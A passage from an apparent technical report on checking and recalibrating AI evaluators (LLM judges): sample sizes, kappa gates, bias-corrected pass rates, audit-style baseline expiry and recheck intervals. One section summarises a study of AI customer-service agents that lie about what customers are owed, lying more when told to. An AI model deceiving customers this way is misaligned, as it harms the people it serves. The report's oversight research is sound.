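Suppose the company wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of the answers its evaluator passes are dangerous. Setting *v* to 0.001 and the probability to 0.95 gives *n* = 2,995, so people would have to read that many passed answers without finding a dangerous one. This would cost about 59,900 dollars and, at the pace Singh and colleagues reported, take 1,200 to 1,800 hours. If the graders found a single dangerous answer, the company would need about 4,740 answers in total.

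The usual sample of 300 is far too small here. If 0.1 percent of passed answers were dangerous, about 90 would get through each month, but a sample of 300 passed answers would have only a 26 percent chance of including at least one. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* passed answers contains no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the dangerous share is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean answers rule out only rates above about 1 percent.

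The company can learn more for the same money by planting dangerous answers. If the evaluator catches all 59 planted ones, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of that kind. If fewer than 1 percent of incoming answers are dangerous, then probably fewer than 0.05 percent of all answers are both dangerous and missed. This depends on the planted answers resembling real dangerous ones and on a sound estimate of how common the real ones are.

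### A gate with two sets of 30 items

Some researchers set pass marks for an AI evaluator in advance, but apply them to small samples. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether AI customer-service agents lie about what a customer is owed, using a language model to judge each conversation.

To choose that judge, two annotators independently labelled 60 conversations without seeing any judge's output, then settled their disagreements. Half of the conversations formed a development set. The other half formed a held-out set, which the annotators labelled only after the researchers had fixed the grading prompt. On each set, a judge needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15 percent. The false-positive rate here is the share of the judge's lie labels that people rejected, not the share of honest conversations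 it mislabelled. Two of the five candidates, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed.

A sample of 30 items gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with people. If a judge agrees on 28 of 30, or 93 percent, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 78 to 99 percent. If the judge's true agreement rate were at the lower end, it would agree on 28 or more items only 2.5 percent of the time. If it were at the upper end, it would agree on 28 or fewer just as rarely.

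Suppose half of the conversations contain lies and the judge labels half of them as lies. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so the interval for kappa runs from about 0.56 to 0.98, with the pass mark of 0.70 well inside it. A kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of 15 percent. McGraw Hill's *Exhibit EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces the AICPA's limits, puts the upper limit on the error rate at 14.9 percent after one error in 30 items and 19.6 percent after two. To demonstrate a kappa of 0.70 with 95 percent confidence, a judge would therefore need to label at least 29 of 30 conversations correctly.

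The actual gate uses only the observed kappa, so 26 of 30 would be enough in this example. A judge whose true kappa is 0.60 would pass one set about 26 percent of the time. Requiring a pass on both sets cuts this to about 7 percent, but a judge whose true kappa is 0.80 would then fail at least one set about 32 percent of the time.

The published results vary as widely as these calculations suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, with a kappa of 0.638 on the development set and a perfect 1.000 on the held-out set. All five candidates did better on the held-out set, which may have been easier. Each judge graded every conversation three times, which measures its consistency but adds no evidence about how it would grade other conversations.

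Passing the gate did not guarantee similar results on a larger set either. The researchers had the other four judges re-grade stored conversations and compared their results with GPT-5.1's. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had passed, gave deception rates that differed by 6.8 percentage points on average, while Gemini's differed by 3.4. On how often customers detected the lies, however, GPT-5.4-mini, which had failed, differed by 27 points on average. GPT-5.1's grades are not ground truth, so these gaps measure similarity rather than accuracy. The paper's main comparisons, such as agents lying more when told to, held with every judge. A small gate may be adequate for differences that large, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether an evaluator has drifted by a few points.

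### Correcting the pass rate

The human sample can also correct the evaluator's overall pass rate. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The evaluator passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so its observed pass rate is

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving this for θ gives the correction formula that Lee and colleagues use.

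Suppose the evaluator passes 80 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of good answers is then (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 77 percent.

Now suppose the evaluator's specificity has fallen unnoticed to 0.50 since the last human check. With the same pass rate of 80 percent, only 0.30 / 0.45, or 67 percent, of answers are good. A company that still uses the old baseline reports 77 percent, so it counts about 10,000 bad answers a month as good. It also believes that about 6,900 bad answers get past the evaluator each month, when the real number is about 16,700.

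Even when the baseline is current, the corrected figure has a margin of error, because the company has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. With a very large number of AI verdicts, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

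Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human sample. For 300 randomly chosen answers, of which about 69 are bad, the margin is plus or minus 5.1 percentage points. Using the 100,000 AI verdicts makes the estimate slightly less precise than just reporting the share of the same 300 answers that people judged good, which would have a margin of 4.8 points.

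*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes both error rates in its estimate, and an extension lets the rates differ between groups of answers, such as short and long ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data in a simpler way. It starts with the evaluator's pass rate on all the answers, then adds the average gap between the human and AI verdicts in the sample:

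$$\hat\theta = \text{AI pass rate on all answers} + (\text{human pass rate} - \text{AI pass rate})_{\text{sample}}$$

If the evaluator passes 80 percent of all answers, and in a sample of 300 it passes 240 while people pass 231, the gap is −3 percentage points and the estimated human pass rate is 77 percent. The human verdicts are needed only to estimate the gap, which varies less from answer to answer than the verdicts themselves when the evaluator usually agrees with people.

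When the AI often disagrees with the human verdicts, this estimate can be less precise than one based on the human verdicts alone. A refinement takes a weighted average of the two estimates, relying on the AI only as far as it helps. With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the estimate from human verdicts alone, but in practice the company has to estimate that weight.

| Method, using the same 300 human verdicts | Margin of error around 77% |
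|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±5.1 points |
| Human verdicts alone | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±3.5 points |

Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the human sample comes from the work being measured. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate becomes biased if the company reuses an old sample after the share of good answers has changed. Suppose the share falls from 77 to 50 percent while the evaluator's error rates stay the same. The evaluator now passes 62.5 percent of answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 3-point gap and gives about 59 percent, while the correction formula gives the correct 50 percent. The correction formula is safer between human checks, as long as the evaluator's error rates don't change.

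### Certifying that failures are rare enough

A company may need to know only whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a limit, such as 25 percent bad answers, and not need an estimate of the rate itself. *Noisy but Valid* provides a test for this. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the chatbot only if the evidence makes that unlikely.

With the evaluator above, the test would work as follows:

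1. People's verdicts on the 300 answers show that the evaluator fails 70 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones.
2. If exactly 25 percent of answers were bad, the evaluator would fail 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or 21.25 percent of all answers.
3. The company lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in both error rates. At 95 percent confidence, it falls to about 18.4 percent.
4. The evaluator fails 20 percent of the 100,000 answers, which is above 18.4 percent, so the company can't certify the chatbot.

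The true failure rate is 23 percent, so the chatbot should have passed. If the company had known the evaluator's error rates exactly, the threshold would have been about 21 percent and the chatbot would have passed. The researchers call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap". Grading another million answers with the same evaluator would barely narrow the gap, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

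The paper also derives the condition under which this test beats a direct test of the human verdicts. The evaluator in this example does not meet it, so the company would have a better chance of certifying the chatbot by ignoring the AI verdicts. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test beat the direct test when the evaluators were capable, but tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually better still. The paper's test relies on approximations that become less accurate when failures are rare, and its guarantee holds only if the evaluator's error rates have not changed since they were measured.

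### A limit on what the AI verdicts can save

There is a ceiling on how much any such method can help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the benefit as the factor by which AI verdicts multiply the effective number of human ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly sampled items, the best possible factor for any unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

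where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, so buying more of them cannot raise the ceiling.

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor at most two, whenever the evaluator agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. The evaluator then makes at least as many errors as there are bad answers to find. This is likely when a new model is better than the model judging it.

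The company's original evaluator is at the edge of the condition, because agreement and the share of good answers are both 90 percent. Its correlation with the human verdicts is 0.44, so the factor is only 1.25. Its 100,000 verdicts add as much information about the overall share of good answers as 74 more human verdicts, which would cost about 1,500 dollars.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better.

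The limit rises if the evaluator makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades, reaching four if it makes half as many. An evaluator can be more accurate than the system when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Sampling some groups of answers more heavily can also help a little.

High agreement does not guarantee any saving. An evaluator with 90 percent agreement could make all its errors in one direction and misstate the pass rate by 10 points. To be sure of ranking two systems correctly, a company would then need them to differ by more than 20 points. An evaluator can even reverse the ranking. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the evaluator gets right, plus some others. The best system disagrees with the evaluator most often, so the evaluator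 ranks it last.

#### When to use the human verdicts alone

If the company needs only an overall pass rate, using the human verdicts alone is often better. This requires no assumptions about the evaluator, and the company must buy the verdicts for the gate anyway.

Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent for it to help, and just above that level it helps only when about half the answers are good. With both at 90 percent, it helps when between 17 and 83 percent of answers are good. For a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, both would have to be about 93 percent. They tested seven AI judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini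 was good enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

Prediction-powered inference is worth adding when the human sample is recent and the evaluator is good, because it could reduce the number of human verdicts the company needs by as much as half. The company still needs an evaluator whose individual verdicts it can trust, because a human sample of 300 cannot show which of the other 99,700 answers to block.

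### Choosing the pass mark

The company can define the pass mark in several ways, and an evaluator can meet one and fail another. The table shows the results of four pass marks for the company's original evaluator, which agrees with people on 270 of 300 answers but passes half of the bad ones.

| Pass mark | Example | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement | Above 85% | Passes | So does an evaluator that passes everything |
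| Cohen's kappa | At least 0.70 | Fails, at 0.44 | Strictness depends on the mix of answers |
| Bound on serious errors | Misses fewer than 10% of bad answers | Fails, missing 50% | Needs many bad answers |
| As good as a human grader | Agrees with graders as well as they agree with one another | Depends on the measure | Poor graders make it easy to pass |

A pass mark set at a fixed level of agreement is easy to explain, but it is safe only when good and bad answers are about equally common and both kinds of error are about equally serious.

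The same kappa pass mark can be much stricter on one sample than on another. If people and the evaluator each pass half the answers, a kappa of 0.70 allows an error rate of 15 percent. If they each pass 90 percent, it allows only 5.4 percent. An organisation that copies the mark from a study with a balanced sample may therefore make its test much stricter without intending to.

Of the four, only a bound on serious errors starts from the harm the company can tolerate. If it can tolerate 1,000 bad answers reaching customers each month, and about 10,000 of the month's answers are bad, the evaluator must catch at least 90 percent of them. According to the table that Derks checked, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 29 bad answers with no misses, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. People would have to grade about 610 randomly chosen answers to find 61 bad ones, which would cost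 12,200 dollars. The company also needs to limit how many good answers the evaluator wrongly fails, because an evaluator that failed every answer would never miss a bad one.

#### As good as a human grader

When human graders disagree so much that no evaluator could reach a fixed pass mark, the company can instead check whether the evaluator does as well as one of those graders. Netflix's acceptance band uses the same idea. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test for this that needs only a modest number of human-labelled examples. In trials with six models on ten datasets, the models could sometimes replace human annotators, depending on the model and the prompt.

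That test was designed for datasets in which the same people label every item, but large grading teams rarely work that way. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws a fixed number of human verdicts to form a panel, then replaces one of them with the AI's verdict. It repeats this on many resamples of the items. The evaluator passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. With three graders per item, 100 items would cost the company 6,000 dollars, the same as its usual check.

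The choice of agreement measure can determine whether an evaluator passes. Suppose each of the company's graders errs independently on 10 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones. Two graders then agree on 82 percent of answers. Suppose the evaluator also agrees with a grader on 82 percent of answers, but misses 50 percent of bad answers, while a grader misses 10 percent. By raw agreement, the evaluator is as good as a person. Its kappa with a grader is only 0.26, however, compared with 0.39 between two graders.

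Like Netflix's band, this test sets no minimum standard, so the company should probably use it only alongside a bound on serious errors.

#### Passing an evaluator for some answers only

An evaluator that fails on the whole workload may still be reliable on part of it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge give a verdict only when its measured uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if it is still too uncertain. Using items with known correct verdicts, they calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate among the verdicts the judge would give. They then choose the uncertainty cut-offs that allow the most verdicts while keeping that limit below a target.

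With a target error rate of 20 percent, one judge accepted about 45 percent of answers to a set of trivia questions without searching. Trying many cut-offs on the same items weakens the guarantee because one may look good by luck, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that allows for this. They determined the correct verdicts by comparing answers with reference answers, partly using another language model, so a company using the method for a gate would need human verdicts instead. It would also need enough graders to judge all the answers on which the evaluator abstains.

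## Deciding when a baseline expires

A passed check describes the evaluator as it was when people graded the sample. The company relies on that result for verdicts the evaluator issues weeks or months later, so it needs a rule for how long the result counts. Financial auditors have detailed rules on this because they often want to rely on a test from the previous year.

### What auditors may carry over

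PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, covers when a baseline expires in paragraphs B28 to B33, under the name "benchmarking". It applies to fully automated controls, such as a program that blocks payment of an invoice unless it matches an order. A program generally doesn't skip steps as a tired person might, so the auditor may test it once and treat the result as a baseline.

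In later years the auditor may rely on that baseline without repeating the test, on two conditions. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and someone must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline. A reliable report of the dates on which the company's programs were last compiled can serve as evidence. The method suits purchased software especially well if the vendor doesn't let anyone alter the source code. The auditor must also consider the data a program depends on, because a correct interest calculation gives wrong results if its table of rates is corrupted.

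Even then the baseline does not last indefinitely. The auditor should set a new one after a period that depends on the circumstances, and the PCAOB lists five factors to weigh. All five carry over to an AI evaluator:

- **The company's IT controls.** A baseline can last longer if few people can edit the evaluator's prompt and the system logs every edit.
- **Known changes to the program.** A corrected typo in the prompt matters less than a new rubric, although even small edits can shift scores.
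- **Other related tests.** If the company re-scores an anchor set every day, it can wait longer between full checks.
- **The consequences of errors.** An evaluator that screens medical advice needs a newer baseline than one that sorts feedback forms.
- **Other business conditions.** The PCAOB's example is a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts. Once staff start posting credits, which are negative amounts, the control stops working although nobody has touched the code.

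The negative amounts are an example of covariate shift in accounting. An evaluator that people checked on English refund questions may fail in the same way when the company starts selling in Spain.

A quarter without customer complaints might justify a smaller sample for the next check, but it does not replace the check or renew the baseline. Similarly, under AS 2201, auditors may not conclude that a control works just because their other tests found no errors in the accounts, though they may consider this when deciding how much to test.

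#### The limit of three audits

AS 2201 sets no maximum period, but the international standard, ISA 330, does. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board publishes a national version, ASA 330, which conforms with it. Under ASA 330, an auditor who wants to use evidence from a previous audit must retest a control if changes have affected the relevance of that evidence. Otherwise, the auditor must still test the control at least once in every third audit. With yearly audits, one test can therefore support three years of reliance.

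Two other auditing requirements are useful for a gate on AI evaluators. The auditor must test some controls in every audit, so that a firm cannot test everything in one year and nothing in the next two. In the current period, the auditor must also test any control over a significant risk, however recently it last passed. A company using an AI evaluator could likewise rotate its full checks among low-risk topics but have people re-grade answers about medicine doses every time.

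The IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 330, is revising the standard and released a draft on 5 August (IAASB, 2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. The new rules would apply to accounting periods starting about 18 months after approval, roughly from mid-2029. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the draft still allows evidence from earlier periods and adds guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls. Auditors have similar doubts about their own software. At technology roundtables that the IAASB (2026) reported on in February, participants wanted clearer guidance on managing tools that are opaque, adapt over time or do not always give the same output.

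### Which AI evaluators stay the same

Benchmarking depends on software that stays the same. Some AI evaluators meet that condition and many do not.

| Evaluator | What the company can verify | How far an old baseline carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model with a locked prompt and settings, grading stable work | That every file is identical | Nearly as far as for a benchmarked control |
| The same evaluator, grading changing work | The files, and the topics, languages and lengths of incoming items | Only to work like the original sample |
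| Hosted model with a dated version name | Its own prompt and settings, but not the model | For a short period, with frequent anchor checks |
| Hosted model whose name always points to the latest version | Its own prompt and settings | Hardly at all, since any release may end it |
| Evaluator that rewrites its own prompt or searches the web | Whatever it logs | Only if the company freezes the prompt and the sources |

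For a downloaded model, the company can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. A checksum is better evidence than a compilation date that the model hasn't changed. It should cover the software that runs the model as well as the weights, because Sunkavalli could not rule out that such software caused some of the score changes between model versions.

With a hosted model, the company has to trust the provider. The apparent silent change to GPT-4o under one dated name suggests that a version name alone is weak evidence that a model is unchanged. The rules in AS 2201 on outside service providers, such as payroll firms, fit this situation better. They let the auditor use a report by the provider's own auditor. If a significant period has passed since the tests in that report, the auditor also has to ask whether the provider has announced changes, whether its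 contracts, staff contacts or data have changed, and whether anyone has found errors in its processing. The need for new evidence grows with the time elapsed and the importance of the service. A company could ask its model provider for the same information, but few providers are likely to have an independent report on whether their model still grades essays as it did when the baseline was collected.

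The analogy is imperfect even for a frozen evaluator. A program that blocks unmatched invoices runs the same few lines of code on each one, so a few examples show how it works. A language model has no separate rule for each kind of answer that the company could check this way. Its baseline is an estimate from a sample and applies only to the kind of work in that sample.

Auditors also have more chance to recover from a mistake. If they find a broken control before they sign off the accounts, they can test the underlying payments directly. By the time a company finds a broken evaluator, it may already have sent its customers thousands of bad answers. For both reasons, three years would be far too long for most AI evaluators.

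### Change triggers

An expiry date limits the damage from changes nobody notices. When the company does know about a change, it should not wait for the date. The following events should end or suspend a baseline:

- The provider updates, replaces or retires the judge model.
- Someone edits the prompt, the rubric, the response format or a setting such as the amount of randomness in the output.
- The company changes the software that runs the model, or compresses the model to make it cheaper.
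- The reference answers, policy documents or web sources that the evaluator consults change. These are the equivalent of the table of interest rates.
- The company replaces or retrains the system that produces the answers.
- Developers start to use the evaluator's scores as a training target.
- The incoming work moves outside the range of the sample, for example when a new language exceeds 5 percent of answers.
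- The organisation changes its standard, as the retailer did when it halved its refund period.
- The anchor set raises an alarm.

When the only trigger is a change to the evaluator, the company can run the new version on answers people have already graded instead of collecting a full new sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this requires no new human verdicts. Testing a new evaluator on the company's latest 300 graded answers costs only the AI calls. Reusing the answers works as long as they still resemble current work and nobody has used them to tune the new version.

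People have to grade again when the rubric changes, because the stored verdicts are then out of date, and also when the graded system changes. Companies are probably most tempted to skip regrading in the second case, because the evaluator hasn't changed since it passed.

### Reusing a baseline for a different graded system

Fiedler tested this shortcut with two fairly small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, and two larger models judged whether each answer was right. Fiedler then estimated the difference in accuracy between Gemma and Qwen in several ways. A shared calibration corrects both models' scores with one set of measured error rates, while separate calibrations use a different set for each model.

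The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
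| Prediction-powered inference, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model by about 5 points, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Correcting the scores this way was worse than leaving them uncorrected. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking, with an estimate of −21.8 points.

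This happened because the judges made different errors on the two models' answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it accepted so many of Gemma's wrong answers.

*J* is also the denominator of the correction formula that Lee and colleagues use, which makes a low value doubly harmful. Let ε be the difference between the pass rate the evaluator actually gives the new system and the rate that the old error rates would predict. The corrected figure is then wrong by

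$$\frac{\varepsilon}{J}$$

A mismatch of 2 points becomes an error of about 3 points when *J* is 0.65 and 20 points when *J* is 0.10.

A decent evaluator can also make a decline in quality look like an improvement. Suppose the company's evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 on its current chatbot, 77 percent of whose answers are good. Only 72 percent of a new chatbot's answers are good, but its bad answers are more fluent, and the evaluator's specificity on them is 0.50. The evaluator passes 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.50 × 0.28, or 82.4 percent, of the new answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.824 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or about 81 percent. The company therefore reports a 4-point improvement, although quality has fallen by 5 points.

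Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each graded model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the company shouldn't share the calibration across models. This test gave a clear warning in biology, where the interval for Mistral Large ran from −0.46 to −0.13. It gave no such warning in maths, where the intervals for both judges included zero even though both shared estimates put Gemma behind with high confidence in what was practically a tie.

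The maths result is more worrying for a gate than the biology result. An evaluator with a *J* of 0.09 is barely better than guessing and would fail any sensible pass mark, so a working gate should catch the biology failure. The maths judges had values between 0.40 and 0.67, comparable to the evaluators in this report's examples. Fiedler's detailed results do not show how often reuse goes wrong, because they cover only two graded models and two subjects, and the other subjects gave more mixed results. But they are enough reason to treat a new graded system as a change trigger by default. If separate checks show that an evaluator makes similar errors on several versions of a system, the company has some grounds for sharing a baseline among them.

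### Deriving an interval from costs

Triggers leave the changes that nobody announces and no monitor catches. For these the company needs a fixed interval, and it can calculate a reasonable one from three numbers:

- *C* is the cost of a check.
- *r* is the average number of harmful changes per month.
- *h* is the harm done in each month that a change goes unnoticed.

If the company checks every *T* months, it spends *C*/*T* a month on checks. During each interval, *rT* harmful changes occur on average. A change is equally likely to come at any time, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 months on average and does harm worth *hT*/2. The expected harm per interval is *rT* × *hT*/2, and dividing by *T* gives the harm per month. The total monthly cost is

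$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{r\,h\,T}{2}$$

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second one large. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to *T* to zero:

$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{r\,h}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{r\,h}}$$

The company's check costs 6,000 dollars. Suppose a harmful change happens about once every ten months, so *r* is 0.1. If each change lets through an extra 2,000 bad answers a month, and each bad answer costs 5 dollars, then *h* is 10,000 dollars. *T* is therefore the square root of 12,000/1,000, or about 3.5 months. At that interval, the company spends about 1,730 dollars a month on checks and expects the same amount of harm from unnoticed changes, because the two terms are always equal at the best interval.

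The same formula covers gradual drift. If the monthly harm starts at zero after each check and rises by 1,000 dollars each month, that figure replaces *r* × *h*, and the answer is again 3.5 months.

#### When the rate of change is uncertain

Nobody has good figures for *r*. But the interval *T* depends on the square root of *r*, so a fourfold error in *r* changes *T* by only a factor of two.

| Harmful changes | Best interval | Monthly cost at best interval | Monthly cost if checked every 3.5 months |
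|---|---|---|---|
| One in 40 months (*r* = 0.025) | 6.9 months | $1,730 | $2,170 |
| One in 10 months (*r* = 0.1) | 3.5 months | $3,460 | $3,460 |
| One in 2.5 months (*r* = 0.4) | 1.7 months | $6,930 | $8,660 |

A company that assumes one change in ten months and is wrong by a factor of four in either direction pays 25 percent more than necessary, so it can start with a rough guess. The last row somewhat overstates the urgency because the formula adds up the harm from successive changes, even when the first has already broken the evaluator. If a second change adds no harm, the best interval in that row is a little over two months.

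A clean record gives only limited reassurance. If a company's checks find no harmful change in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25 a month at 95 percent confidence, because at that rate a year would pass without a change 5 percent of the time. The best interval for that rate is 2.2 months. Five weeks without a harmful change found, as in Netflix's trial, rule out only rates above about 2.6 a month.

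#### What the simple formula omits

The formula assumes that a check always detects a change. If each check has only a 50 percent chance of detecting a change, some changes are missed several times, and the average time a change goes unnoticed rises from *T*/2 to 3*T*/2. The best interval then falls to two months.

It also leaves out the cost of failing a good evaluator. In the 300-item test, which allows at most eight errors, an evaluator with a 2 percent error rate fails 15 percent of the time. If each such failure leads to a day of human grading, at about 66,000 dollars, false alarms add 9,900 dollars to the expected cost of a check. *C* is then 15,900 dollars, and the best interval becomes 5.6 months. False alarms would cost more than the grading for the check, so the company might do better to enlarge the sample than to check more often.

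Good triggers also allow a longer interval, because *r* includes only the harmful changes that the triggers and the anchor set miss. If the two together catch three of every four harmful changes promptly, *r* drops from 0.1 to 0.025, and the company can wait almost seven months between scheduled checks. It still has to pay for the checks that the triggers cause.

When developers optimise a system against the evaluator, the baseline should expire after a set number of training steps. If the expiry is set in calendar months, a whole training run can fit between two checks. People face the same trade-off between the effort of checking and the harm of finding a problem late when they decide how often to inspect an AI's work within one long task.

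### Adjusting the interval from past results

Laboratories have to decide how often to recalibrate scales, thermometers and other instruments. Joint guidelines from two international bodies, one for laboratory accreditation and one for legal metrology (ILAC-G24/OIML D 10), recommend starting with an interval based on experience, the manufacturer's advice, how heavily people use the instrument and how much an error would matter. The laboratory then adjusts the interval as calibration results come in. The guidelines discourage keeping an interval based on an engineer's intuition without reviewing it.

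They describe several methods, and most of them have a clear counterpart for AI evaluators:

- **Staircase.** If a calibration finds the instrument comfortably within its permitted error, for example within 80 percent of it, the laboratory lengthens the next interval. If the instrument is outside the permitted error, the laboratory shortens it.
- **Control chart.** The laboratory plots successive results over time, estimates the drift and its variability, and calculates when the instrument is likely to go out of tolerance.
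- **Time in use.** The laboratory counts hours of operation instead of months. A company could count verdicts or training steps.
- **Checks in service.** The laboratory makes frequent, simple checks of a few critical values with a portable device, and sends the instrument for full calibration if one is out of range. Daily re-scoring of an anchor set does the same job.

The staircase is easy to run but unreliable with small human samples. Suppose the company lengthens the interval after six or fewer errors in 300, keeps it the same after seven or eight, and shortens it after nine or more, which also counts as a failed check. An evaluator with a constant error rate of 2 percent would have its interval lengthened about 60 percent of the time and fail 15 percent of the time, so the schedule would keep changing even though the evaluator had not. A laboratory can usually repeat a measurement until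 the noise is small compared with the permitted error, but each extra human verdict costs the company 20 dollars. A control chart that combines several checks would be steadier, but quarterly checks provide only four points a year.

The bigger difference between a scale and an AI evaluator is how they fail. A worn scale tends to drift gradually, so its past results help predict its next one. An evaluator on a hosted model may match people perfectly for a year, then change overnight when the provider replaces the model. Its good record does little to predict when that will happen. Adaptive intervals are therefore best suited to gradual changes, such as shifts in the mix of work or in graders' standards.

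#### Deciding from the data when to buy labels

Machine-learning researchers have tried to use live data instead of past checks to decide when to recheck a model. In *MLDemon* (2021), Ginart, Zhang and Zou proposed a monitor that estimates a deployed model's current accuracy from its stream of unlabelled inputs, which costs nothing extra, and a small number of expert labels. The monitor decides when to request more labels within a fixed budget. It estimated accuracy better than existing methods on several datasets that changed over time, and the researchers proved that its worst-case error shrinks at the best possible rate for a broad class of drifts.

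*MLDemon* predates LLM judges, but its principle of collecting human verdicts when the inputs start to look different still applies. For an AI evaluator, the signal might be longer answers, new topics or a sudden change in the pass rate. This approach misses changes that don't affect the inputs. When the retailer shortened its refund period, the customers' questions and the chatbot's answers looked the same as before. Also, *MLDemon* only produces an estimate and does not stop the model from working, so a company would have to connect it to a gate that does.

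### Combining dates, triggers and adaptive intervals

A fixed expiry date is crude, but it takes effect even if everyone has forgotten about the evaluator, and an outsider can easily verify it. US medical laboratories must repeat certain calibration checks at least every six months. However, an evaluator can break the day after it passes, and developers who know the date may hold back a risky change until the check is over. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing of their tests at different company sites from year to year, and a company could similarly run the check on a random day in the last month before expiry.

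Triggers take effect at once, but only for changes that someone detects and reports. An engineer under pressure to release a new prompt has a reason to call it a minor edit. The company can avoid relying on the engineer's judgement by having software compute a checksum of the prompt, settings and model version, and close the gate whenever it differs from the one in the baseline record. Even trivial edits would then close the gate, but re-scoring the stored sample would usually be enough to reopen it the same day.

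Adaptive intervals save money when an evaluator is stable, and they direct human grading where it is most needed. They also give the company an incentive to interpret borderline results generously, since good results mean fewer checks. The safest arrangement is probably to let past results and live signals shorten the interval at any time, but lengthen it only up to a maximum the company sets in advance.

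For the company in the example, that could mean a baseline expires after at most three or four months for a hosted judge and perhaps six for a downloaded one. The triggers above would still apply throughout. These figures follow from assumed costs, and no study appears to have tested them. A company with ten times the harm per month would need to check about every five weeks.

A baseline's period should start on the date of the sampled answers, not on the date someone signs the results. If people take six weeks to grade 300 answers and settle disagreements, a three-month baseline is half used up when it comes into force. The company also has to begin the next check early enough to finish before the current baseline expires. Using two graders, and a third for disagreements, requires 654 verdicts. At the pace Singh and colleagues reported, these take 260 to 390 hours, or 26 to 39 hours for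 each of ten graders. If they grade for six hours a day, as Singh's annotators did, they need between four and seven working days. A company that starts on the day of expiry would have to keep its gate shut for about a working week.

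## Blocking use, restoring it and reviewing past verdicts
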